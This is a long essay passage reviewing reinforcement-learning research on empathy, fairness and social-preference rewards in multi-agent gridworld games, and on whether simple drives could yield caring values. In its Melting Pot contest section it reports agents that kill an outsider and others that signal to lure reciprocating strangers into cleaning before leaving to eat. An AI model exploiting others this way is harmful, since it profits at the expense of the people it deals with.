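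The setup made decoding easy, however. Both agents had identical expression networks, so whatever the possessor learned about itself was also true of its partner. Such a system would misread a person who smiles when nervous, or an animal of another species. The partner could not hide or fake its expression. The possessor also received the partner's five numbers through a separate input, so it did not have to find a face in a scene or work out whose feelings it was seeing, and it could not shut that input off.

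*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) had already dealt with part of this problem. Its agent turns red when it is in "pain", meaning that an injury has made its movements differ from its predictions. The agent sees its own color, and a learning rule based on the timing of nerve impulses links the sight of red to the pain. When another agent later turns red, the first agent's pain neurons become active, and it learns to press a switch that lets the other escape. Some of its neurons respond only to its own actions, so it can tell the other's pain from its own and doesn't turn red itself. But both agents use the same color for pain, and the designers made relief from shared pain the motive for the rescue.

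Feng and colleagues also discuss how a baby could learn such a link without seeing its own face. It can hear itself cry, and caregivers often imitate its expressions, so it sees a happy face when it is happy. For facial expressions, then, part of the necessary information comes from people who already respond to babies, which makes it part of the environment rather than one of the drives.

These models also don't explain where the strength of the concern comes from. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) used inhibitory neurons to set different levels of empathy, and found that agents with more empathy were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help. They note that psychological experiments with people show the same correlation. But any agent with an adjustable weight on others would show it too,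 so the match is weak evidence that the agents' empathy resembles ours.

Albarracin and colleagues state that their model sets the agent's concern from outside rather than deriving it from the agent's own needs. With that concern fixed at λ = 0.6, an agent played 100 rounds against a partner that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, whereas most people would have stopped after a few rounds. The agent earned nothing, while the partner earned 5 points per round.

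## Rewards for fairness, influence and others' outcomes

Most gridworld agents have no bodily needs, so designers add a social preference term to the points the agents collect. These terms range from containing almost no concern for others to containing a lot. Agents' helping one another is more informative when their term contains less of this concern.

The table orders the main terms roughly from the most built-in concern to the least:

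| Reward term | What raises the agent's reward | What it needs to know about others |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on others (w) | Others score more | Their points |
| Another's options | Another agent can reach more states | Where it could go |
| Social value orientation | The division of points is close to a preferred one | Their points |
| Inequity aversion | Gaps in points get smaller | Their points |
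| Social influence | Others act differently because of the agent | Their actions |

The last two columns vary independently. An agent can want another agent to do well without seeing that agent's score, and an envious agent can watch a rival's score closely.

### Aversion to unequal scores

Hughes and colleagues adapted their term from a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two agents it is

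reward = own points − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

With more than two agents, the formula averages the gaps over all the others. Hughes and colleagues describe α as a crude model of envy and β as a crude model of guilt. Rearranging the formula gives the weight w on the partner's points, which is β / (1 − β) when the agent is ahead and −α / (1 + α) when it is behind. The best values they found were β = 0.05 and α = 5, so w is about 0.05 for a guilty agent and −0.83 for an envious one. An envious agent would give up as much as 0.83 points to reduce a richer partner's score by one point.

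The guilt penalty is stronger than it looks, because in a gridworld it applies at every step while an agent is ahead. Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of reward that fade with time. Suppose a total keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next. If an agent stays ahead of everyone, eating an apple earns it 1 point, but the resulting guilt subtracts 0.05 points at once, slightly less at the next step, and about 2 points in total.

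Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five agents. Every agent could fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. In Clean Up, guilty agents collected far more than selfish ones, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, an earlier version of Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It disliked being behind, so it fired at the agents that took too many. The points lost to the beam offset a large part of the gain.

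The same drives also led agents to act in ways that didn't raise their own scores. In a smaller game, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its remaining apples to the other. Guilty agents often did this, while selfish agents never did. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbor's apples. Hughes and colleagues compare these results with laboratory experiments in which people decide how much of a sum to give a stranger, and most offer between 10% and 50%. The results are similar, but Fehr and Schmidt designed their formula to fit human behavior in such experiments.

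Hughes and colleagues also delayed the fairness signal, and its benefit disappeared in both games. A moderate delay should have mattered less if the signal helped only by making selfish behavior less profitable overall, so its timing evidently matters too. Learners that discount the future hardly respond to the slow damage from overharvesting, but a penalty for being ahead arrives while the agent is still harvesting. The fairness signal therefore works partly as an early warning, which a better learner might need less. This makes it harder to credit all of the cooperation to a concern with fairness.

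Hughes and colleagues did not use team reward as a baseline because they thought it "assumes away" the question of how altruism arises in individuals. That is a fair objection to team reward as an explanation, but their own agents also start with access to everyone's score and a built-in aversion to differences, which leaves much of the same question open. Hughes and colleagues also found that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt worked in Clean Up only when most of the group had it.

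### A preferred division

Social value orientation is a psychologist's measure of how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. Some people maximize their own share, while others prefer to maximize the total, the other person's share or their own lead. McKee and colleagues turned this into a reward in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*. They describe each division of points by an angle:

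angle = arctan (others' average points / own points)

reward = own points − k × |preferred angle − actual angle|

Here k sets the strength of the preference. A preferred angle of 0° is a preference for the agent to have everything, 45° for equal shares, and 90° for the others to have everything. The angle depends only on the ratio, so one apple each satisfies a 45° preference as well as a hundred apples each.

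McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In some populations, all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. Equality in the table is 1 if everyone earns the same amount and 0 if one agent gets everything:

| Preferred angle | Commons Harvest: return | Commons Harvest: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
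|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Commons Harvest, the pure altruists collected the most and had by far the lowest equality. Most of the agents worked for the group, and a few specialized in eating the apples, even though they preferred that others have them. Judged only by its return of 1,553, this society would look like the most successful in the table. McKee and colleagues warned in 2020 that collective return "can mask high levels of inequality", and added the median agent's return as a second measure. By that measure, mixed populations did better than uniform ones in both games.

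Within one mixed population per game, individual agents with larger angles cleaned more, left more endangered apples alone and kept farther away from others while harvesting. They also tended to leave for the river while there were still apples to eat, whereas more selfish agents waited until the orchard was nearly empty. Nobody programmed these habits, so the experiment does show that a short reward formula can produce several kinds of considerate behavior. But the agents' generosity followed from the angles, which the designers chose.

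Later work studied groups whose members differ. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) examined how mixed preferences help agents deal with unfamiliar partners. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave agents unequal opportunities. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, and they stopped moving. With a social value orientation, they aimed their beams at the high earners, which narrowed the gap. Neither reaction is much like human fairness, since most people with a better-paid friend don't stop working or attack the friend.

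Demir and colleagues fixed this by comparing each agent's running total with its own highest and lowest totals so far. An agent at 70% of its own range then counts as doing equally well whether each apple gives it a reward of 0.5 or 1.5. Both groups became more cooperative, and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners. But the new drive takes longer to specify than "dislike unequal scores", which produced the wrong behavior as soon as the agents differed.

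### Influence and options

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a reward that doesn't depend on how others are doing. An agent earns extra for changing what others do:

reward = a × own points + b × influence

The agent calculates its influence on a neighbor from two sets of probabilities for the neighbor's actions. The first set is based on what the agent just did, and the second is averaged over everything the agent might have done. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For example, if a neighbor would walk toward the orchard 50% of the time on average, but does so 80% of the time after seeing the agent move, the influence is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. The influence is zero if the neighbor ignores the agent.

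Agents rewarded for influencing others collected more in both Clean Up and Harvest than agents without this reward. In one recording from Clean Up, an agent influences its neighbor by being informative. It moves only when it is going after an apple, so its movement shows the neighbor that there is an apple out of view, and the neighbor follows.

Jaques and colleagues compared agents rewarded for influence with two good baselines. The first could see the others' actions but got no reward for influence. In a later experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to estimate its own influence, and the second baseline learned the same predictions without the reward. The agents rewarded for influence did better than both baselines. They also did better than the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, even though they had no access to others' points.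 However, the published results come from the best settings the researchers found, with five training runs each, so they probably overstate the advantage somewhat.

This is a serious counterexample to the idea that cooperation in these games needs a built-in concern for others, so it also weakens cooperation as evidence of caring. An agent can get as much influence reward by frightening a neighbor as by helping it, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative. The reward also gives an agent no reason to help anyone who cannot respond. In Yoshida and Man's first food-sharing task, the hungry partner could not act, so the possessor's influence on it would always have been zero, whether or not the partner ate.

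Jaques and colleagues let agents send each other symbols, and rewarded the senders for influence while the listeners' movements earned only their own points. Listeners were free to ignore the symbols and had no reason to react unless doing so helped them score, so senders had to be useful to have influence. Agents that responded more to messages did earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. With repeated meetings, a sender that lied would also lose its influence, but Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold between strangers who meet once.

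Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, also avoided using another agent's points in the door-opening test that Cannell cites. The helper's reward is, roughly,

reward = number of states the other agent can reach

If the other agent is shut in a room of nine squares next to an empty room of the same size, opening the door raises the number of squares it can reach from 9 to 18. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea in three environments where another agent needed help to succeed.

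Although the formula has no points or goals, it contains more concern for others than inequity aversion does, because the helper has no goal of its own that competes with the other agent's freedom. But the formula leaves out what the other agent would like. For example, someone who has given up gambling may be grateful to a friend who hides the casino's address, but this reward would be higher for a friend who offers a lift there.

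### Rewards chosen by selection

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the extra reward term. Nature had no designer, so a supporter of the compact generator hypothesis could ask whether selection would produce a similar term. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this with simulated evolution in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents learned during the games, while a slower process copied and mutated the reward they learned from.

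The extra reward came from a tiny network with two hidden units. Its inputs were the recent points of all five agents in the game, which leaves 14 adjustable numbers. This is about as compact as a social drive could be, if we don't count whatever measures the others' points. Wang and colleagues tried three arrangements:

| Groups | Reward network | Selected for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own points | No better than selfish agents in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
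| Sorted by cooperativeness | One per agent | The agent's own points | High returns in both games |
| Random | One for the whole group | The group's total points | High returns in both games |

Sorting the agents without giving them a reward network did not help. The successful groups did about as well as agents with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

When all five agents shared a network, their concern for others arguably came from group selection. Selection kept the networks that raised the group's total points, so the researchers had moved a team reward from the agent's lifetime to its evolution. Each policy's success still depended on its own agent's points, but the drive it learned from was selected for raising the group's total.

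The sorted groups are more interesting, because selection there used only an agent's own points. Generosity helped an agent score because generous agents played with one another. But the researchers sorted the agents, by how many steps each had spent cleaning in Clean Up and by how far its return fell below the group average in Harvest. The agents didn't have to recognize a cooperative partner or detect one that was pretending.

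A supporter can reply that relatives also live together and groups also compete in nature, so selection for a social drive is not artificial. I think this reply explains how evolution could produce a simple innate drive to help others. It doesn't show that caring can be derived from hunger and curiosity, because the agents got their concern for others from selection and did not learn it from selfish drives.

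Selection also produced different drives in the two games, not one general-purpose drive, even though both games are about apples. In Clean Up, one of the network's two final weights was near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs, perhaps because an agent there also has to mind others taking too much. This difference fits Yudkowsky's picture of values as the products of a particular history, although each drive is still described by only 14 numbers.

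Researchers also perform a kind of group selection. McKee and colleagues tried several values of k and kept the one with the highest collective return, and Hughes and colleagues searched over values of α and β. Experiments like these start with a social drive whose strength the researchers have already fitted to the game.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Wang and colleagues admitted that their agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, and suggested replacing it with something more like a smile or a frown. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have now removed the others' rewards entirely. Each agent judges the others in four steps:

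1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
2. It applies the same model to what another agent saw and did, which gives the reward it would have received in the other's place.
3. It keeps a fading total of these estimates for each of the others.
4. It puts the totals into an ordinary social preference term.

An agent that has eaten apples can therefore tell that another agent has just had something good. Mohamed and colleagues compare this to people imagining themselves in someone else's situation. The method resembles Yoshida and Man's decoder, but the agent interprets events instead of expressions.

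The agents still have a lot of information. During training, each receives every agent's observations and actions, and in the main tests the same event is worth the same amount to every agent. Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that see only part of the map and agents that value apples differently.

They used three kinds of social term. Benevolence adds the others' average total, multiplied by a weight. Inequity aversion works as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. Social value orientation combines the agent's own total and the others' in a fixed ratio. An agent can add the term to its reward, or use its estimates only when it updates its policy, so that an action becomes more likely if the others then do better than expected.

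Some agents also had a look-ahead, which adds the future reward an agent would expect in another agent's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off, even though apples will soon grow.

Clean Up had five players in this study and Commons Harvest had seven. The third game, Escape Room, is a small test of volunteering. At each step, an agent stays where it is, pulls a lever or stands at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least half of the agents pull it at the same step, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10 points. With five agents, the group scores highest when three pull the lever and two stand at the door, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 points. A selfish agent never gains by pulling, because only the others benefit.

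Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings for each kind of learner using three training runs. They then kept those settings fixed and trained new agents from scratch with eight new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Because these eight runs didn't affect the choice of settings, their results avoid much of the upward bias that comes from reporting the best of many attempts.

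The table gives average results for the settings with the best collective return in the first three runs. The agents with "true rewards" received everyone's actual points:

| | Escape Room: total | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 27.9 |
| **Benevolence, true rewards** | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
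| **Benevolence, own model** | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| **Inequity aversion, true rewards** | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| **Inequity aversion, own model** | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

Benevolent agents with their own reward model used it in the policy update, while inequity-averse agents used theirs in the reward, along with the look-ahead. In all three games, agents learned to cooperate without seeing anyone else's reward. In Escape Room, an agent that had learned what leaving was worth could recognize the benefit when another agent left. Agents with true rewards did clearly better only in Commons Harvest, where the reward model was least reliable. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards had a large loss in that game because they fired beams at one another, and the loss varied enormously between runs.

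### Who did the cleaning

The benevolent group with true rewards gathered the most apples in the Clean Up column, about 1,530, but its poorest member earned nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Their reward counted the others' apples, so they had no incentive to change this. Among people, we would probably call this exploitation, even though the group looks the most cooperative when judged only by its total.

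The inequity-averse group with its own reward model gathered 1,353 apples, about 12% fewer. Each agent ate roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues measure the difference with Nash welfare, essentially the geometric mean of the agents' returns. Nash welfare would be 306 if five agents shared 1,530 apples equally, but about 116 if four shared them equally and the fifth got nothing. The actual figures were 70 for the benevolent group and 270 for the inequity-averse one.

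Judging others by one's own experience does not necessarily make agents fair. Benevolent agents that put the same kind of estimates into their reward gathered 1,512 apples but left their poorest member with nothing. Comparing the self-referenced group with inequity-averse agents that had true rewards does not isolate the effect of the reward model, because only the self-referenced group had look-ahead. Adding look-ahead roughly doubled that group's harvest, so without it the group would have gathered fewer than the 964 apples gathered by the group with true rewards.

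Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards made the cleaners look poorer than they were, and that a strong aversion to being ahead stopped the others from eating. The earlier calculation, in which a guilty agent gains 1 point from an apple but loses 2, shows how that could happen. They have not tested the explanation directly.

How much fairness reduced the harvest also depended on the size of the group. With seven agents, the most productive benevolent group with true rewards gathered 2,609 apples, but two of its members got nothing. A self-referenced, inequity-averse group gathered 1,069, or 59% less, although its poorest agent earned 116. With three agents, inequity-averse groups gathered 820 apples with true rewards and 664 with the agents' own model. The 12% figure therefore describes only five agents on one map.

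In Commons Harvest, the extra apples of the benevolent group with true rewards went almost entirely to one agent, which ate about 560 of the group's 657. The result hardest to explain by social drives came from a control group, whose agents added only their own fading total to their reward and used no information about others. They gathered 302 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents. Of all the learners in that game, they had the highest Nash welfare and the best-off poorest agent, at 31.2. So changing only the size and timing of an agent's own reward can make a group richer and fairer by these measures.

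The benevolent self-referenced agents also look less impressive when compared with the control. Their 416 apples are almost twice the selfish agents' 211, but only 38% more than the control's 302, and the 95% confidence intervals for 416 and 302 overlap.

Escape Room has a different problem, because some agents must lose points on the lever in every episode. In every group that reached the best total, the same three agents lost a point each time and the same two collected 10 points each. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a "standing ledger", which records how each agent has done over many episodes and reduces the reward of those that have been ahead. With it, inequity-averse agents shared the losses, and the worst-off agent gained 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

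The lost points show that the agents were far from agreeing to take turns. With the ledger, each of the five agents pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull in 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 18%, of the episodes, which is what Mohamed and colleagues observed. The agents shared the work evenly over many episodes, but they did no better than chance at coordinating who would pull in each one.

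Mohamed and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, which is estimating how someone else is doing, from motivational empathy, which is wanting them to do well. Their reward model provides the estimate, and the social term provides the motive. The reward model makes the drive much more realistic and, like Yoshida and Man's decoder, makes a short list of drives more plausible. But the researchers still wrote the motive into the agents and tuned its strength to benefit the group. If the sign of the benevolent term were reversed, an agent could use the same estimates to make the others worse off.

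## Small agents in narrow worlds

In Yoshida and Man's first food-sharing task, the agent with the food can either eat it or pass it on, so an agent choosing at random would share half the time. A person who wants to help a friend must notice that something is wrong, work out what would help and judge whether the friend would welcome it, and can go wrong at every step. Agents can fail in more ways in Clean Up, but cleaning the river is still almost the only way they can help each other. The agents' behavior counts as evidence about human caring only if it extends beyond the conditions in which they trained and also holds for far larger learners in richer worlds.

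### How much there was to learn

An agent that holds the food and sees both agents' energy levels faces four situations, because each level is either high or low. In each, it can pass the food or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and 4 bits are enough to record which one it learned. The reward formula alone takes more than 4 bits to write. The compact generator hypothesis requires the drives and the learning algorithm to be much shorter than the values they produce, but here they are much longer. The learned rule still takes only 4 bits to record even if the agent's network stores it in thousands of numbers.

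Clean Up allows more complicated behavior, but a good strategy still fits in a paragraph. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules one team wrote by hand. The agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others at the wall harvest apples from then on. A cleaner leaves for the orchard when it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or when it has seen two or three other players in the water. It goes back after three steps in the grass without seeing an apple. Apart from a few others, the remaining rules keep agents out of range of other players' beams and turn latecomers into extra cleaners. As with Gallego's programs, behavior this easy to describe can't test whether a short recipe produces intricate values.

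### A market for two kinds of fruit

A supporter can reply that the same kind of learner would do more in a world with more to do. The best evidence for this comes from Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 16 agents, ten at a time, in a world with apple and banana trees. Some agents were good at growing apples but preferred to eat bananas, and others were the reverse. The agents were rewarded for eating fruit and penalized for going hungry and for moving, and the reward had no term for trade or for other agents.

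The agents learned to grow one fruit and exchange it for the other. When Johanson and colleagues changed the supply of fruit or the demand for it, prices mostly moved as an economics textbook would predict. When walls separated a region rich in apples from one rich in bananas, each region developed its own prices. A third region lay between them, and its agents could trade with both sides. After Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees there by three quarters, about half of its agents became merchants, which bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive. The established merchants earned 22% more than the other apple growers in the region and 32% more than the other banana growers. To trade this way, they had to give up fruit that they could have eaten at once.

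The same rewards did not produce merchants when the middle region had half its trees or more, or when Johanson and colleagues removed the walls. So a few simple rewards can lead to social behavior that takes much longer to describe than the rewards do, and much of the extra length comes from the world. The compact generator hypothesis leads one to expect this. But the designers also helped by giving agents ready-made actions, such as offering one banana for three apples, and the program carried out the exchange whenever two nearby offers matched.

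None of this is caring, because a merchant that carries bananas to apple growers feeds them for its own profit. Johanson and colleagues make a similar point with an old story about a pencil, in which loggers, miners and sailors across the world help make it without any interest in pencils. The market is good evidence that simple rewards can produce intricate behavior, but it also shows how much agents can cooperate while pursuing only their own reward.

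### Unfamiliar partners

A person who is considerate only toward the people they grew up with would not seem very caring. Melting Pot, the collection of games that includes Commons Harvest, tests something similar by training a group of agents in one game and then putting some of them among players the group has never met. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the agents already know the game, so any difficulty should come from the unfamiliar players. In some tests a few strangers join the trained group, and in others a few trained agents join a group of strangers. The strangers in Clean Up include free riders, players that take turns, and players that clean only if others do.

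*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the original collection of about 85 such tests. To its designers, passing them seemed to require an understanding of trust, generosity and forgiveness. A contest in 2023 gave people a good reason to look for ways to pass without it. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 new tests in four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winning entry, whose agents had not learned anything, was the set of hand-written rules with the line at the west wall.

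The ranking counted only the points of a team's own agents. Trivedi and colleagues also looked at how the strangers fared, and found that they often did badly alongside high-scoring agents. In one recording from a game about territory, two agents from the same team kill the only outsider and then share the land between them. The end of the recording, seen alone, would look like considerate behavior. In Clean Up, some agents lined up to recognize one another. One of them then started cleaning, which prompted strangers that were programmed to reciprocate to start cleaning too. The team's agents then left to eat apples.

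People also favor their own group, so this partiality resembles human behavior. But people wrote the winning rules in order to win, and Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written entries neglected strangers more than learned ones did. The contest is therefore weak evidence about whether learned concern stays within the group. It does show that agents can score well among strangers without helping them, so a test of caring has to measure how the strangers do.

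Many studies do not test their agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) used four Melting Pot games but trained and tested its agents on the original versions, with everyone's rewards added into one total. Mohamed and colleagues' agents met the same partners in every episode. Even a perfect score in Melting Pot would cover only part of what transfer requires, because the agents meet new players but never a new kind of trouble. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that applies the same idea to language models.

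### A smaller view and different tastes

Mohamed and colleagues also varied how much of the map each agent could see. In their main experiments, each agent saw the whole map. In another set, it saw only the 15-by-15 block of squares around it. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that had the look-ahead and judged others with their own reward model gathered 1,353 apples with the full view and none with the smaller one. Giving them a memory raised the smaller-view total to only about 400.

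The agents could still tell what was happening to others, since their estimates of others' rewards correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the problem. With the small view, it had to judge another agent's prospects from a different part of the map, so agents that dislike being ahead reacted to gaps that did not exist. Inequity-averse agents given the true rewards gathered 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it.

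The look-ahead was the component that had made this drive work. A designer who wanted the drive to work in both conditions would have to add a rule for when to use the look-ahead, which makes the recipe longer. Benevolent agents, which used their estimates in the policy update, were much less sensitive to the change in view, gathering about 1,280 apples with the small view, almost exactly as many as before. Mohamed and colleagues retuned and retrained all the agents for the smaller view, so the comparison tests whether a drive works in a second world, but not whether an agent trained in one world would stay kind in another.

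In a further test, two of the five agents in Clean Up got 2 points per apple and the others got 1. The two ate about as many apples as the rest, whether or not the others could see their true rewards. We would expect a caring group of people to make some allowance for different appetites, but none of these groups did.

This is unsurprising for agents that judge others by their own rewards, since each assumes an apple is worth the same to everyone. Byrnes describes the human version in *Social drives 1*, where sympathy can lead us to want for others what we would like ourselves. But the agents that were shown others' true rewards made no clear use of them. Mohamed and colleagues caution that they reused settings chosen for agents with equal tastes. A proper test would need a drive that responds to the difference when agents can see it, such as a strong dislike of being ahead.

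### Sharing on a changing map

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built a set of gridworlds around bodily needs with both upper and lower limits. In the sharing task, two agents share a 5-by-5 grid with a single food tile, and only one can eat at a time. An agent loses points for going hungry and earns points whenever the other eats, so the designer had already written some concern for the other agent into the score.

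Each agent trained for about a million steps. When the layout was always the same, the best learners scored about −4, compared with −88 for agents that moved at random and 48.5 for hand-written rules. When the layout changed in every episode and the test used new layouts, the best learner scored −82, and nine of the twelve types of learner did slightly worse than random. The hand-written rules still scored 41.5.

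Pihlakas's other tasks suggest that the learners' trouble went beyond memorizing a map and failing to learn to share: they could not regulate their own food intake when the map changed. Q-learners could find food well on unfamiliar maps, and they matched the hand-written rules when they could eat without limit. But when a single agent had to keep its own food level within bounds, all the learners scored about −91, no better than random, while the hand-written rules scored 8. Their sharing scores on changing maps are therefore little evidence of whether they would look after another agent. Changing the layout also makes training harder, so the drop in the sharing task reflects both poor learning and poor transfer. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, scored 11 on new layouts after one practice episode, but Pihlakas ran only one trial.

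### Concern that learning could undo

Even if an agent's concern extends to new situations, it may not last. This matters most for the simplest version of the compact generator hypothesis, in which caring grows from drives that concern only oneself. In 2023, Beren Millidge proposed how such drives could produce caring. A brain cannot experience every situation, so it learns to predict reward from its picture of the world. "I am eating" and "my friend is eating" look similar in that picture, so the brain may predict reward for both, and the friend's meal seems good too. On this account, empathy is a by-product of the way mammals learn.

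Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that the brain learns from experience to tell similar situations apart when their results differ. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look similar, until the child tastes it. Likewise, seeing a friend eat doesn't make a person less hungry, and the brain will learn that. It must be able to distinguish the two situations anyway, so that the person chews only when they are the one eating.

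The update rule for learning from reward makes the argument more exact. Suppose the spillover gives a friend's meal an initial value of s, and each time I watch the friend eat, my brain corrects a fraction α of the error. If the meals bring me no reward, the value after n of them is

value = s × (1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1, about 12% of the initial value remains after 20 meals, and 0.5% after 50. If an innate drive gives me a reward of w whenever my friend eats, the value instead approaches w whatever s was, so resemblance sets only the starting level of my concern.

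Byrnes allows for an exception, in which some evolved mechanism prevents the correction. Mohamed and colleagues' agents have a mechanism that does this. Each agent fits its reward model only to its own experience and then applies it to others, so it never learns that another agent's apple brings it nothing. Although the addition to the program was small, the designers did add something to protect the spillover from correction. In Yoshida and Man's first task, by contrast, possessors without coupling did not help even when they could see their partner's energy. This fits Byrnes's view, but the partner's energy arrived through a separate input, so there was little resemblance to cause spillover.

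A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that caring about others may need no extra mechanism when their well-being predicts one's own, as it does for young children. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits as soon as their situation changes, and that teenagers are notorious for caring little about their parents' well-being even while they depend on it. The reader replied that people keep expecting good results from being nice because it brings them in almost every environment. That explains too little, because kindness that lasts only while it brings benefits should disappear toward people who can never return it.

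Testing this would take a long experiment. Researchers could first let selfish agents share every meal, so that each gains when the other finds food and therefore learns to help. They could then end the sharing, make helping slightly reduce the helper's own reward, and keep the agents learning for many times longer than the first phase took. If Byrnes's argument is right, the helping will fade unless the agents also have a small built-in w. If the helping lasted without one, that would be some of the best evidence so far for the simplest version of the hypothesis. Experiments that stop the learning before testing the agents cannot show whether helping would last, because what the agents value is fixed from then on.

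### How small the experiments are

The following table compares two of these studies with a human childhood. The number of adjustable values in a network is a rough counterpart to the number of connections in a brain, and the last column counts one step as one second:

| | Adjustable values or connections | Size of group | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mohamed and colleagues, Escape Room** | about 5,400 | 2 to 12 | 500,000 steps (6 days) |
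| **Mohamed and colleagues, Clean Up** | about 2 million | 3 to 7 | 5 million steps (58 days) |
| **Johanson and colleagues, fruit market** | – | 10 of 16 at a time | 800 million steps (25 years) |
| **Human childhood** | about 100 trillion | family, school, town | 570 million seconds (18 years) |

The network sizes are estimates from the published layers and leave out the reward models. The comparison of time is also crude, since a child takes in far more in a second than an agent does in a step. Even so, training length is not always the main difference. Johanson and colleagues' agents, which learned to trade two kinds of fruit, trained for more steps than a childhood has seconds. The number of connections differs much more, by a factor of about 50 million between the Clean Up network and the brain.

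The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which can hold about 6 billion bits at two bits each. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it takes about 36 bits to name the neuron at the end of a connection. A list of all 100 trillion connections would take about 3.6 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019. Genes can instead supply rules for growing a brain, and experience can adjust it.

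The genomic bottleneck is too wide to imply a short list of drives. Three thousand lines of pseudocode, which is in the range Byrnes guessed for the human reward function, would take about a million bits, and the genome could hold more than 6,000 such programs. It has room for Yudkowsky's thousand shards if rules for growing a brain can specify them. Zador used the bottleneck to argue that animals are born with a great deal of useful structure in compressed form.

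### What a larger learner might do

More capacity could deepen an agent's concern. An agent with a larger network can tell its partners apart, remember who helped whom, and predict that a friend will be hungry tomorrow. Mohamed and colleagues' experiments with the smaller view hint at this. In Clean Up, adding memory raised the benevolent agents' harvest from about 1,280 apples to 1,725, and they divided it better than any other group. In Commons Harvest, however, the same change lowered their harvest from 646 to 482, and doubling the training time made little difference.

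More capacity could also weaken an agent's concern for others. If that concern rests on confusing their situation with its own, an agent that makes finer distinctions should lose it sooner. A real social drive has the weakness that Byrnes sees in sympathy, which is that looking away from a suffering friend can bring relief just as helping does.

Yoshida and Man's possessor could not escape this way, because it could not shut off the input that carried its partner's state. Suppose it could turn away, and that a partner out of sight added nothing to its shortfall. With the numbers from their first task, feeding a hungry partner would reduce the shortfall by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, while turning away would reduce it by 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50 with no risk of going hungry. An agent that learned this would stop helping, even though its drive had not changed. Kindness in a small agent may therefore depend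 partly on its being unable to turn away.

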